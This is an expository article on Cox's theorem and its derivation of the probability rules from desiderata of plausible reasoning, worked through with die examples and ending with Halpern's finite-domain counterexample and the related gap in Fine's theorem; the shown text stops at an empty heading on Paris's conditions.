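# Cox's theorem and Knuth's theorem: why plausible reasoning should follow probability theory, and what the proofs assume

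## What does it mean to derive the rules of probability?

Cox's theorem comes from *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), in which the American physicist Richard Cox set out a few conditions for measuring the plausibility of statements with real numbers, chiefly that the numbers should agree with ordinary logic. He argued that only the rules of probability meet these conditions, apart from a change of scale. Two other physicists, Kevin Knuth and John Skilling, later derived the same rules by starting from the way statements imply one another.

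Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from properties one might want in any system of plausible reasoning, and the proof does not use frequencies. This answers an objection that arises because many statisticians reserve the word "probability" for the long-run frequency of a repeatable event. From their standpoint, as Van Horn (2003) points out in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, there is no reason to expect rules for frequencies to suit degrees of plausibility. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, gives an example of plausible reasoning about a single event. A policeman sees a masked man crawl out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery, and concludes at once that the man is dishonest. He has not deduced this, since the man might own the shop and be on his way home from a masquerade party. The conclusion is still very plausible, although nobody can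 repeat that night many times and count how often the man is dishonest.

### Statements about a die

The examples here all use one roll of a six-sided die. A proposition is an unambiguous statement that is either true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. "The roll is even" is a proposition, but "the roll is high" is too vague to be one until somebody decides which numbers count as high. Van Horn distinguishes this vagueness from uncertainty. Fuzzy logic assigns degrees of truth to descriptions that can fit more or less well, while Cox's subject is how strongly information supports a statement that is definitely true or false.

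Let A be "the roll is even", B "the roll is greater than three" and S "the roll is a six". Three connectives build new propositions out of old ones:

- A AND B is true when both parts are, so for a roll of 4 or 6.
- A OR B is true when at least one part is, so for 2, 4, 5 or 6. This is the inclusive "or". Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, illustrates it with a notice threatening to prosecute anyone hunting or fishing on the land, which gives no exemption to people who do both.
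- NOT A is true when A is false, so for 1, 3 or 5.

NOT (A AND B) means that at least one of the two parts is false, so it is true for 1, 2, 3 and 5. It does not mean that both are false, which would require the roll to be odd and three or less. OR can be defined using NOT and AND, since "even or greater than three" is the same statement as "not both odd and three or less". Cox therefore needs assumptions only about NOT and AND.

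S implies A, because a six is always even. It follows that if the roll is not even, it is not a six. Jaynes warns against reading implication as physical causation. For example, rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, but the clouds cause the rain.

Reasoning can go further than deduction. Learning that the roll is even does not prove that it is a six, but it makes a six more plausible. Learning that the roll is not a six rules out one way for it to be even, so "even" becomes less plausible. Jaynes calls such patterns weak syllogisms and holds that scientists accept or reject theories almost entirely through them.

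How plausible a statement is depends on what one takes as given. The conditional plausibility (A|C) is the plausibility of A if C is true. Here C will be the background information that someone has rolled a fair die and one of the numbers 1 to 6 is on top. Let A be the statement that the number is even, and B the statement that it is above three. Then (A|B and C) should be larger than (A|C), since two of the three numbers above three are even, compared with three of all six. At this stage (A|C) is just a real number, and a larger number means greater plausibility. The supposition may be false, since people often reason about what would follow if a false statement were true, but it must not contradict itself. For example, the plausibility of a six, supposing the roll is both even and odd, has no meaning in Cox's system.

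### The rules themselves

On the usual scale certainty is 1, impossibility is 0, and each face of the fair die has probability 1/6. The sum rule is that the probabilities of two statements that cannot both be true add to give the probability that one of them is true. Applied twice, it gives p(A|C) = 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2 for an even roll. A statement and its denial exhaust the possibilities, so

p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1.

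The probability that at least one of two statements is true is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both are true, because the sum counts the overlap twice. For "even or greater than three" on a fair die, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the count of four faces out of six.

The product rule covers AND:

p(A and B|C) = p(A|B and C) × p(B|C).

Half the faces are greater than three, and two thirds of those are even, so the probability of both is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

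Bayes' theorem comes from writing the product rule twice. "Six and even" is the same statement as "even and six", so the two products must be equal, and dividing through gives

p(S|A and C) = p(A|S and C) × p(S|C) / p(A|C) = (1 × 1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The prior probability of a six, its probability before the new information, was 1/6. Learning that the roll is even doubles it to 1/3. The weak syllogism gave only the direction of this change, while probability theory also gives its size. It also gives the size of the change in the other weak syllogism, where learning that the roll is not a six lowers the probability of "even" from 1/2 to 2/5.

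### Axioms, bets and consistency

The most familiar approach is to stipulate these rules. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov did so in a 1933 German monograph, published in English as Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*. His system represents the die as a set of six elementary events, and "even" as the subset containing 2, 4 and 6. It assigns each subset a non-negative probability and the whole set a probability of 1. If two subsets have no element in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B is defined as the probability of A AND B divided by the probability of B, provided the probability of B is not zero. Multiplying both sides of this definition by the probability of B gives the product rule.

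Kolmogorov thought probability theory should be developed from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra", whatever its elements might represent. He appealed to frequencies to explain why the axioms suit the world. In a long series of die rolls, the number showing a two or a four is the number of twos plus the number of fours, so the proportions add, and it seems appropriate for probabilities to add as well. This is a good reason to use the sum rule for dice, but it gives little reason to use it for the policeman, who is judging a single event.

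In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for a statement as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a promise to pay one unit of money if the statement proves true. If the person's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose trades that cost the person money whatever happens (Terenin and Draper, 2015, *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability*).

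Cox starts from the number (A|C) and two axioms, without using repeated trials or money. One axiom is that the plausibility of a statement, on given information, determines the plausibility of its denial. The other is that the plausibility of two statements together depends only on the plausibility of the first and the plausibility of the second given that the first is true. Cox was replying in part to the Victorian logician John Venn, who doubted that testimony, memory, long calculations and induction could all obey one set of laws. Cox saw a common structure in several of them, in which a failure at any step can spoil the whole. For example, a bank statement's final balance is more likely to be wrong the more sums the statement contains, and a run of luck at dice is less probable the longer it has to last.

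Neither axiom contains addition or multiplication. Both operations come from requiring consistency, because the same statement can be written in several logically equivalent ways, and each must lead to the same number. Cox expressed this requirement as functional equations, in which the unknown is a function, and solved them.

In practice, Cox's approach differs from Kolmogorov's mostly in the product rule. Kolmogorov's product rule is true by definition, so a critic may ask why the quantity it defines should be called the plausibility of A given B. Cox starts with the plausibility of A given B and then proves the product rule for it.

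### Unique up to a change of scale

Cox's theorem is a uniqueness theorem. In Van Horn's version, for any system that meets the requirements, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function p that turns its plausibilities into numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the product and sum rules. Applying such a function, called regrading, relabels the plausibilities but keeps their order. A system that can be regraded into probability is isomorphic to probability, meaning that the two differ only in scale.

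Temperature works the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is higher on both scales, but its number is twice the first only in Celsius, so whether one day is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale. Cox himself drew the comparison with thermodynamics. Carnot's principle, which limits the efficiency of heat engines, holds on any temperature scale, and Cox wanted principles of inference that would hold however one measured plausibility.

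The regrading can be more complicated than the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose somebody reports the square of every probability. "Even" and "greater than three" each get 1/4, "even, supposing greater than three" gets 4/9, and "even and greater than three" gets 1/9. The product rule still holds, since 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9. The sum rule changes form, because "even" and "odd" now add up to 1/2, and it is their square roots that add up to 1. The scale is awkward, but anyone who used it consistently would rank every statement about the die just as a user of ordinary probability does.

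Other systems differ from probability by more than scale. Suppose the plausibility of A AND B is the smaller of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B supposing A. If "greater than three" has plausibility 0.5, and "even, supposing greater than three" has 0.7, then both together have 0.5, the same as "greater than three" alone, even though the extra condition might fail. In probability theory, adding a condition to a statement with non-zero probability leaves the probability unchanged only if the condition is certain given that statement, so no regrading will turn this system into probability. Van Horn shows that it violates the requirement that the plausibility of a conjunction rise strictly whenever either of those two plausibilities does. Anybody who prefers a system that is not isomorphic to probability has to reject at least one requirement, and the theorem helps to identify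 which.

Deriving the rules does not assign a probability to anything. The probabilities for a fair die satisfy the sum and product rules, but so do those for a loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. For the loaded die, "even" has probability 7/10, and learning that the roll is even raises the probability of a six from 1/2 to 5/7. To get 1/6 for each face, one must also judge that the information gives no more reason to expect any face than any other. Manufacturers make dice symmetrical and of even density so that this judgement will be right. Cox thought such cases exceptional. He thought most probabilities are imprecise, more like the length of a trail of smoke than a count of children on a playground, and that some have no value at all on the information supposed. His example is the chance of thundershowers in the Shenandoah Valley tonight, given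 only that Aboriginal Australians hunt with dingoes.

### The people

Long before Cox, Leibniz considered the lack of a logic of uncertain reasoning a great defect of logic. The economist John Maynard Keynes developed the idea of such a logic systematically in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Cox read it some thirty years before finishing his own book, and wrote that nothing he had read on the subject since had made a stronger impression on him. The mathematician George Pólya, in books of 1945 and 1954, collected patterns of plausible reasoning that mathematicians use, but described them only qualitatively. Cox's article appeared in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1946, and his book in 1961.

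The British statistician I. J. Good published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which treats degrees of belief, including belief in mathematical theorems. Good's central character is "You", a person trying to reason sensibly under uncertainty. The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned "You" into an imaginary robot that has to reason by explicit rules, and he did more than anyone to make Cox's argument known. He was writing about plausible reasoning by 1957, and his book on probability, published after his death, is based on Cox's theorem. Knuth and Skilling published their derivation, which starts from the symmetries of ordered sets of statements, in 2012.

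### Valid proofs and compelling premises

People who dispute Cox's theorem may be disputing whether its conclusion follows from its premises or whether a reasonable person has to accept those premises. The first question is mathematical. Terenin and Draper judge Cox's own proof incomplete, because the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a measure of plausibility that satisfies the stated axioms but violates the product rule. Adding premises can repair a proof of this kind, but it cannot settle the second question. It can even make the premises harder to accept, if the new one is less believable than the others.

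Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, gives several sets of assumptions from which a theorem like Cox's follows, and finds all of them "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". Van Horn defends a similar set as reasonable demands on a general logic of plausible inference. The two could agree on every line of the proofs and still disagree about whether the assumptions are reasonable. Someone could also accept every step of Cox's derivation but reject the premise that each plausibility is one real number, which Van Horn considers arguably the deepest difference between probability and its rivals. For example, they might think it takes two numbers to describe ignorance about an untested die, one for how far the evidence supports a six and another for how far it counts against a six.

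## How does Cox's argument reach the product and sum rules?

Cox derived the rule for AND first, then the rule for NOT, and the rule for OR follows from those two. Jaynes makes the argument easier to follow by starting with a list of what he wants from a system of plausible reasoning. He calls these desiderata instead of axioms because they are goals, and only the mathematics can show whether any system, or more than one, meets them all.

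### Jaynes's desiderata

The first desideratum is that degrees of plausibility are real numbers. Jaynes thought this was practically unavoidable because his imaginary robot has to store each plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. He also wants continuity, so that a tiny increase in plausibility changes the number only slightly.

The second desideratum is qualitative agreement with common sense. Suppose the robot learns that a die favours even numbers, but the balance among the even numbers is the same as before. "Even" has become more plausible, while the plausibility of "greater than three, supposing even" has not changed. Then "odd" must become less plausible, and "even and greater than three" must become more plausible or stay equally plausible.

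The third desideratum is consistency, which for Jaynes has three parts:

- (a) If the robot can reason its way to a conclusion by more than one route, every route must give the same result.
- (b) The robot takes into account all the relevant evidence it has.
- (c) The robot represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities.

The derivation of the product and sum rules uses only part (a). Part (c) justifies giving every face of a fair die the same plausibility, since relabelling the faces doesn't change the state of knowledge.

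The whole argument requires logically equivalent statements to be equally plausible. Jaynes thought this almost too trivial to mention, but he mentioned it because George Boole, the founder of the algebra of logic, got it wrong. Boole once mistook two different propositions for the same one, and saw no contradiction in their having different plausibilities.

### Which plausibilities determine a conjunction?

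Let A again be "the roll is even", B "the roll is greater than three" and C the background information. To judge whether A and B are both true, the robot can start with B, which involves (B|C). If B is true, the robot still has to decide about A, and the relevant number is now (A|B and C). If B is false, the conjunction is false whatever A may be. These two numbers should therefore be enough, and Cox's axiom for AND becomes

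(A and B|C) = F[(B|C), (A|B and C)],

where F is an unknown function of two numbers. "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", so starting with A must give the same answer.

Cox illustrated the axiom with Sir John Maundeville's claim that on a clear day one can still see Noah's Ark on top of Mount Ararat. For this to be probable on his word, it must be probable that he was writing from memory and not imagination. If he was, it must be probable that his memory was sound. If both are true, it must be probable that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. The plausibility of each step is judged on the assumption that the earlier steps are true.

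The plausibility of "A and B" can't be a function F of only (A|C) and (B|C), the plausibilities of the two statements taken separately. A fair die shows why. "Even" and "odd" are equally plausible, so let h be the number for both. "Even and odd" is impossible, so F(h,h) would have to be the number for impossibility. But "even and even" is just "even", so F(h,h) would also have to be h. In a similar example from Jaynes, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but very implausible that both are true.

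The plausibility of (A and B|C) might depend on four numbers: (A|C), (B|C), (A|B and C) and (B|A and C). There are eleven ways to choose two or more of them. According to Jaynes, the engineer Myron Tribus showed in 1969 that nine of the eleven violate common sense in some extreme case. The other two are Cox's choice and the same choice with A and B exchanged.

Van Horn agrees with only some of these eliminations. He rules out, for example, a function of only (A|C) and (A|B and C). If A is certain, as "the roll is a number from one to six" is, then both numbers stand for certainty whatever B is. "A and B" is then as plausible as B, so F would have to turn one fixed pair of numbers into the plausibility of every possible B. But Van Horn finds no compelling argument against adding (A|C) or (B|A and C), or both, to Cox's two numbers. Tribus had objected that some of these larger functions need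 plausibilities based on contradictory information. Van Horn replies that one could give such plausibilities arbitrary values. The axiom is therefore partly a choice, and he keeps Cox's version because it is the simplest that works and because nobody he knows of has disputed it.

Common sense also restricts F. If B becomes more plausible and (A|B and C) stays the same, then "A and B" should become more plausible, unless A is impossible given B. Likewise, if (A|B and C) increases and the plausibility of B stays the same, "A and B" should become more plausible, unless B is impossible. F should also be continuous, because it would be strange if an infinitesimal change in the plausibility of B made the plausibility of "A and B" jump.

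Some people would accept only that the conjunction must not become less plausible. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) sets out axioms like Cox's with this weaker condition, which allows the rule of taking the smaller of the two numbers. The result is possibility theory, in which "A or B" is as plausible as the more plausible of A and B.

### Three statements, two groupings

Let D be "the roll is not a four". A, B and D are all true only when the roll is a six. Write

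x = (B|C), y = (A|B and C), z = (D|A and B and C).

On the usual scale these are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The robot can find the plausibility of all three statements together by two routes. It can combine B with A, which gives F(x,y), and then bring in D, which gives F(F(x,y),z). Alternatively, it can suppose B true and combine A with D on that supposition, which gives F(y,z). Combining this with B gives F(x,F(y,z)). Both routes lead to the same conjunction, so part (a) of consistency requires

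F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z)).

This functional equation goes back to work by the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel in 1826. János Aczél, whose 1966 book on functional equations is the standard reference in this debate, called it the associativity equation.

Multiplication satisfies the associativity equation, since (1/2 × 2/3) × 1/2 and 1/2 × (2/3 × 1/2) are both 1/6. Averaging generally doesn't satisfy it. If F(x,y) = (x + y)/2, then F(F(1,0),0) = F(0.5,0) = 0.25, but F(1,F(0,0)) = F(1,0) = 0.5. The first grouping gives z half the weight and the second gives x half the weight, so the results differ whenever x and z differ. In the die example x and z happen to be equal, so averaging would satisfy the equation there.

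Taking the smaller of two numbers also satisfies the equation, because the smallest of three numbers is the same however they are grouped. Excluding this rule therefore requires strict increase as well as associativity.

Comparing the two routes shows only that the equation holds for values of x, y and z that occur together in some chain of statements. A single die gives finitely many such triples. In the 1946 article, Cox required the equation to hold for arbitrary values, and Halpern's counterexample arises because the comparison does not guarantee this.

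### Why F is multiplication in disguise

Under these conditions there is a function w, which relabels the plausibilities, such that

w(F(x,y)) = w(x) × w(y).

Cox proved this with calculus. The proof below takes the form he gave it in 1961, which Jaynes repeats. F₁ and F₂ denote the rates at which F changes with its first and second arguments. With u = F(x,y) and v = F(y,z), the associativity equation becomes F(x,v) = F(u,z).

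1. Differentiating with respect to x gives F₁(x,v) = F₁(u,z) F₁(x,y). Differentiating with respect to y gives F₂(x,v) F₁(y,z) = F₁(u,z) F₂(x,y).
2. Let G stand for the ratio F₂/F₁. Dividing the second equation by the first gives G(x,v) F₁(y,z) = G(x,y). Multiplying both sides by G(y,z) gives G(x,v) F₂(y,z) = G(x,y) G(y,z).
3. For a fixed x, the left-hand sides in step 2 are the rates at which a single function of y and z changes with y and with z. Differentiating G(x,y) by z must therefore give the same result as differentiating G(x,y) G(y,z) by y. The first result is zero, since G(x,y) does not contain z. So the product G(x,y) G(y,z) does not depend on y.
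4. This can happen only if G(x,y) = r H(x)/H(y) for some function H and some constant r, because H(y) then cancels from the product.
5. Putting this back into step 2 gives F₁(y,z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y,z) = r H(v)/H(z). Together these mean that dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r dz/H(z). Define w(x) as the exponential of the integral of dx/H(x). Integrating then gives w(v) = w(y) × w(z)^r, once w absorbs the constant of integration.
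6. Applying this result to both sides of the associativity equation gives w(x) w(y)^r w(z)^r on one side and w(x) w(y)^r w(z)^(r²) on the other. So r = r². Since F increases in both arguments, r is positive, and it must be 1.

A rule for AND can satisfy all this without looking much like multiplication. One example is F(x,y) = xy/(x + y − xy), or equivalently 1/F = 1/x + 1/y − 1. It is associative because either way of grouping three numbers gives 1/F = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z − 2. The function w(x) = exp(1 − 1/x) turns it into multiplication. For example, somebody using this rule might give "greater than three" a plausibility of 0.591 and "even, supposing greater than three" a plausibility of 0.712, so F gives 0.477 for "greater than three and even". Applying w turns these three numbers into 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, and the third is now the product of the first two.

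### How much smoothness the proof needs

Step 3 uses second derivatives of F and reverses the order of differentiation, which is why Cox assumed in 1946 that F has continuous second derivatives. Aczél showed in 1966 that the same solution follows without assuming F is differentiable, as long as F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative. Van Horn relies on this theorem, whose proof takes eleven pages.

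Building a ruler out of F shows why derivatives are unnecessary. Some value a between impossibility and certainty gets the mark 1, F(a,a) gets 2, F(F(a,a),a) gets 3, and so on. Because F is associative, a value's mark does not depend on how the a's are grouped. Because F is continuous, some value b satisfies F(b,b) = a, and b gets the mark 1/2. Repeating this gives quarters, eighths and finer divisions. The marks stay in order because F is strictly increasing, and continuity extends the ruler to the values in between.

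Combining two values with F adds their marks. Defining w as 1/2 raised to the power of the mark turns this addition into multiplication. For example, if F is ordinary multiplication and a is 1/2, the values 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have marks 1, 2 and 3, and the square root of 1/2, about 0.707, has mark 1/2.

Halpern (2011) explains in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that Aczél also had a version that assumes nothing about F. It starts from OR and requires that, when A and B exclude each other, the plausibility of "A or B" is a continuous and strictly increasing function of their separate plausibilities. It also requires plausibilities to take every value in some range.

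Jaynes did not think much depended on derivatives. If the equations had led to non-differentiable functions, he would have rejected the whole theory as contrary to common sense.

### The product rule and the choice of scale

Putting F back into Cox's axiom gives the product rule for w:

w(A and B|C) = w(A|B and C) × w(B|C).

The product rule determines the values of w for certainty and impossibility. If A is certain given C, it remains certain when B is added, and "A and B" is as plausible as B. The rule becomes w(B|C) = w(A|C) × w(B|C), so w(A|C) must be 1. If A is impossible given C, so is "A and B", and w(A|C) = w(A|C) × w(B|C) for every B that C allows. Only zero and infinity can satisfy this. The two choices are equivalent because w and 1/w both obey the product rule, so Jaynes can let w run from 0 to 1 without loss of generality.

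Other conventions are possible, and Cox left a constant in the rule so that certainty could have any convenient value. For example, certainty is 10 on the scale used in "three chances in ten" and 100 on the scale used in "95 per cent certain." In the 1946 article he also considered a scale on which plausibilities add, apart from a constant, instead of multiplying, which he thought permissible but less convenient. He compared the relation between this scale and the usual one to the relation between entropy and thermodynamic probability in statistical mechanics.

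The product rule alone cannot single out ordinary probability, because every positive power of w also obeys it. Suppose a system reports the square root of every probability. For a fair die, w(even) = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 and w(above three|even) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Their product is √(1/3) ≈ 0.577, which is the value the system reports for "even and above three". The difference between this scale and the ordinary one appears only when NOT is introduced.

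### Two equations for NOT

Cox's other axiom is that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its denial. In terms of w,

w(not A|C) = S(w(A|C)),

where S is an unknown function that falls from S(0) = 1 to S(1) = 0. In classical logic, denying a statement twice gives back the original statement, so

S(S(x)) = x.

Cox called this a rather weak restriction. For example, S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) satisfies it and has the required values S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0.

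A stronger restriction comes from computing the plausibility of a conjunction in two ways. For any two statements J and K, the product rule gives w(J and K|C) = w(J|C) × w(K|J and C). The last factor is S(w(not K|J and C)), and by the product rule again, w(not K|J and C) is w(J and not K|C) divided by w(J|C). Therefore

w(J and K|C) = w(J|C) × S[w(J and not K|C) / w(J|C)].

Exchanging J and K must give the same number. Now choose J and K so that at least one of them has to be true, such as "greater than one" and "three or less". If K is false then J is true, so "J and not K" is simply "not K". Likewise, "K and not J" is simply "not J". Writing x for w(J|C) and y for w(K|C), the two expressions are equal when

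x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y).

On the usual scale, where S(x) = 1 − x, x = 5/6 and y = 1/2 for the die. The left side is 5/6 × (1 − 3/5) = 1/3, and the right side is 1/2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. Both sides equal the probability of a two or a three. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) and the same x and y, the left side is 0.357 and the right side is 0.346, so a robot that used this S would assign two different plausibilities to the same statement.

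To solve the equation, Cox differentiated it with respect to x, to y and to both. He then eliminated terms until he had an expression in one variable equal to the same expression in another, independent variable. Such an expression has to be constant. Integrating twice gives S(x)^m = k x^m + l, where k, l and m are constants. The equation for x and y holds only if l = k², and S(S(x)) = x then requires k = −1. The result is

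S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m),

with m a positive number. Substituting it into the equation turns both sides into (x^m + y^m − 1)^(1/m), which does not change when x and y trade places. Cox assumed in 1946 that S is twice differentiable, and Aczél again obtained the same solution without derivatives.

### From w to probability

The solution for S means that w(A|C)^m + w(not A|C)^m = 1. Defining p = w^m gives the usual sum rule,

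p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1.

The product rule survives the change, because the power of a product is the product of the powers:

p(A and B|C) = p(A|B and C) × p(B|C).

On the square-root scale, rolling a six with a fair die has w = √(1/6) = 0.408, and its denial has w = √(5/6) = 0.913. These add to 1.321, but their squares add to 1, so m is 2 and p = w² is the ordinary probability. Van Horn finds m from a statement that is as plausible as its denial. Such a statement must have probability 1/2, so m has to be the power that turns its w into 1/2. For example, rolling an even number has w = 0.707, whose square is 1/2, so m is again 2.

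*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes probability theory as unique "up to a constant exponent". As Jaynes points out, the exponent adds no freedom beyond the choice of scale. The desiderata already allow w to be any continuous function increasing from 0 to 1, and any positive power of such a function also increases continuously from 0 to 1.

The general rule for OR takes a few more lines. "A or B" is false only when both parts are false, so

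p(A or B|C) = 1 − p(not A and not B|C)
= 1 − p(not A|C) × [1 − p(B|not A and C)]
= p(A|C) + p(not A and B|C)
= p(A|C) + p(B|C) − p(A and B|C).

For "even or greater than three", the third line is 1/2 + 1/6, since five is the only odd number above three on the die. This gives 2/3, as before.

The sum and product rules cover every statement built with AND, OR and NOT. Two statements, A and B, divide the possibilities into four basic conjunctions: both true, only A true, only B true and neither true. For the die, these have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A and B can form 16 logically different statements, and the rules give the probability of each by adding the probabilities of the basic conjunctions that make it true. With four starting statements, there are 16 basic conjunctions and 65,536 different statements, and the same two rules are enough.

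### What the proof assumes

Short accounts of the theorem usually give a short list of premises. For example, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* names three: real numbers, agreement with classical logic when nothing is uncertain, and consistency between different routes to a result. The derivation uses more than this, and Halpern complains that Cox never collected his assumptions in one place. A fuller list is:

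1. **One number.** Each plausibility is a single number, so any two plausibilities can be compared. This is the scalar assumption.
2. **Real numbers.** The numbers are ordinary real numbers, so no two plausibilities differ by an infinitely small amount.
3. **Classical logic.** Every proposition is either true or false, and denying a denial restores the original statement.
4. **Equivalence.** Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible. Equivalent information also has the same effect, so learning A and then B is the same as learning "A and B".
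5. **Lasting certainty.** A statement that is certain, or impossible, given C remains so when someone adds information that does not contradict C.
6. **Existence.** Every plausibility in the derivation has a value, provided that the information it supposes does not contradict itself. Cox's example of the thundershowers shows that he did not expect this of every pair of statements.
7. **Negation.** (A|C) alone determines (not A|C), through the function S.
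8. **Conjunction.** (B|C) and (A|B and C) alone determine (A and B|C), through the function F.
9. **Uniformity.** The same F and S apply to all statements and all background information. Halpern thinks that using the same functions even across different subjects fits the outlook of both Cox and Jaynes.
10. **Behaviour of F.** F is continuous, and it strictly increases in each argument except where the other argument stands for impossibility. Van Horn found that Cox's 1946 proof needs F to be strictly increasing in both arguments or strictly decreasing in both, although Cox did not say so.
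11. **Behaviour of S.** S is strictly decreasing. Cox left this unstated too. Van Horn assumes only that S never increases, and derives the rest with the help of assumption 13.
12. **Smoothness.** F and S have second derivatives, and those of F are continuous. Cox's own proof needs this, but Aczél's does not.
13. **Enough values.** The equations for F and S hold for all numbers in the relevant range, and not only for plausibilities that actually occur. Cox assumed this directly. Van Horn instead makes the density assumption, that there are enough propositions and states of information for plausibilities to come arbitrarily close to every value in the range, and continuity then extends the equations to all of them.

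## Does Cox's theorem hold when there are only finitely many propositions?

Cox's theorem holds for finitely many propositions only with a further assumption. Cox's proof needs the associativity equation to hold throughout a range of values, but finitely many propositions establish it for only finitely many triples of values.

A fair die cannot produce even some simple triples, such as x = y = z = 1/2. A chain with these values needs four nested sets of faces, each half the size of the one before, so the largest must contain at least eight faces, and a die has only six. The die settles that F(1/2,1/2) is 1/4, since one face is half of two and two faces are half of four. The associativity equation then requires F(1/4,1/2) to equal F(1/2,1/4), but no statements about the die have either pair of values. Someone who reasons only about this die could therefore give F(1/4,1/2) and F(1/2,1/4) different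 values without ever contradicting themselves.

This freedom causes no problem for the fair die, because its plausibilities are already ordinary probabilities. In a counterexample to the theorem, both sides of the equation must describe actual statements, but in different parts of the domain.

### A counterexample with twelve possibilities

Halpern presented such a domain at a conference in 1996 and published the full paper in 1999. It has twelve mutually exclusive possibilities, which one can picture as the faces of a twelve-sided die. Each face has a weight:

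| Faces | Weights | All multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | 10⁴ |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | 10⁸ |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | 10¹⁸ |

Dividing weights gives ordinary conditional probabilities. For example, the plausibility of 1 given 1 or 2 is 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. Because the multipliers are large, when the information leaves faces from several groups open, the heaviest of those groups alone determines every plausibility to within 0.002.

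Halpern then changes the weights of faces 10 and 11 for cases where 10, 11 and 12 are all still possible. In those cases, face 10 has weight (3 − δ) × 10¹⁸ and face 11 has weight (2 + δ) × 10¹⁸, where δ is a tiny positive number. If the information rules out any of these three faces, the original weights apply. He calls the resulting measure Bel₀.

For any fixed information, Bel₀ is still an ordinary probability distribution, because the change only moves weight from one face to another. The plausibilities of exclusive statements therefore add, and S(x) = 1 − x. The change affects only how plausibilities given different suppositions are related.

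Halpern chose the weights to produce five ties between different groups, and all five survive the change:

| Plausibility | Ties with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, supposing 1 or 2 | 10, supposing 10 or 11 | 3/5 |
| 1 or 2, supposing 1, 2 or 3 | 4, supposing 4 or 5 | 5/11 |
| 4 or 5, supposing 4, 5 or 6 | 7 or 8, supposing 7, 8 or 9 | 11/19 |
| 4, supposing 4, 5 or 6 | 10 or 11, supposing 10, 11 or 12 | 5/19 |
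| 1, supposing 1, 2 or 3 | 7, supposing 7 or 8 | 3/11 |

Each group of faces now determines one value of F:

- Supposing 4, 5 or 6, the plausibility of "4 or 5" is 11/19. Given that, the plausibility of 4 is 5/11. The plausibility of 4 on the first supposition alone is 5/19, so F(11/19, 5/11) = 5/19.
- In the same way, faces 1 to 3 give F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11.
- Faces 7 to 9 give F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19.
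- Faces 10 to 12 give F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19, because 10 has the reduced weight while all three faces are possible.

Let x = 11/19, y = 5/11 and z = 3/5. Then F(F(x,y),z) = F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19, but F(x,F(y,z)) = F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19, so F is not associative. However, no statement about the twelve faces receives two plausibilities, because no chain of statements has the values x, y and z in that order.

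No regrading turns Bel₀ into probability. A regrading would preserve the five ties, and the regraded values would have to obey the product rule. The regraded plausibility of 10, supposing 10, 11 or 12, would then be the product of the regraded values of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and so would the regraded plausibility of 7, supposing 7, 8 or 9. Both regraded values would therefore be equal. But Bel₀ gives the two original plausibilities different numbers, and a regrading can't give different numbers the same value. Halpern's proof also rules out regradings that are discontinuous or change the order of plausibilities.

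Halpern proves that F can still be infinitely differentiable, symmetric in its two arguments and strictly increasing when neither is zero, with F(x,1) = x and F(x,0) = 0. This is possible because the domain fixes F at only finitely many pairs of values, so a smooth function can match all of them.

Bel₀ is very close to ordinary probability. To keep F increasing, Halpern makes δ too small to reverse the order of any two plausibilities that differed before the change. For example, the plausibility of 7, supposing 2, 7, 8 or 9, is just below 3/19, and (3 − δ)/19 has to stay above it. This alone requires δ to be less than about three billionths, so Bel₀ always differs from probability by less than a billionth. Halpern conjectures that every measure satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to one that is isomorphic to probability, though he leaves open how to define "close". If he is right, the failure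 in finite domains may weaken Cox's argument more than it affects practical calculations.

### The same gap in Fine's theorem

Terrence Fine's book *Theories of Probability* (1973) starts from comparisons such as "A, supposing B, is at least as probable as C, supposing D", instead of from numbers. In one theorem, Fine assumed that these comparisons cover every pair, are transitive and behave sensibly for conjunctions. He concluded that some numerical measure agrees with them and combines conjunctions through an associative function F.

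The order that Bel₀ puts on statements about the twelve faces meets Fine's conditions. But any numbers that preserve this order also preserve the five ties and keep the two final plausibilities unequal, so associativity still fails no matter which of them we choose.

Fine's original version allowed only suppositions that never exclude one another. Halpern meets this restriction by adding a thirteenth possibility, of weight 10⁻⁵, and including it in every supposition. He also mentions that in 1981 Jean-Claude Falmagne had found a similar misuse of a functional equation in a model of how people make choices, and that Falmagne knew of at least two more in psychology.

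### Paris's conditions

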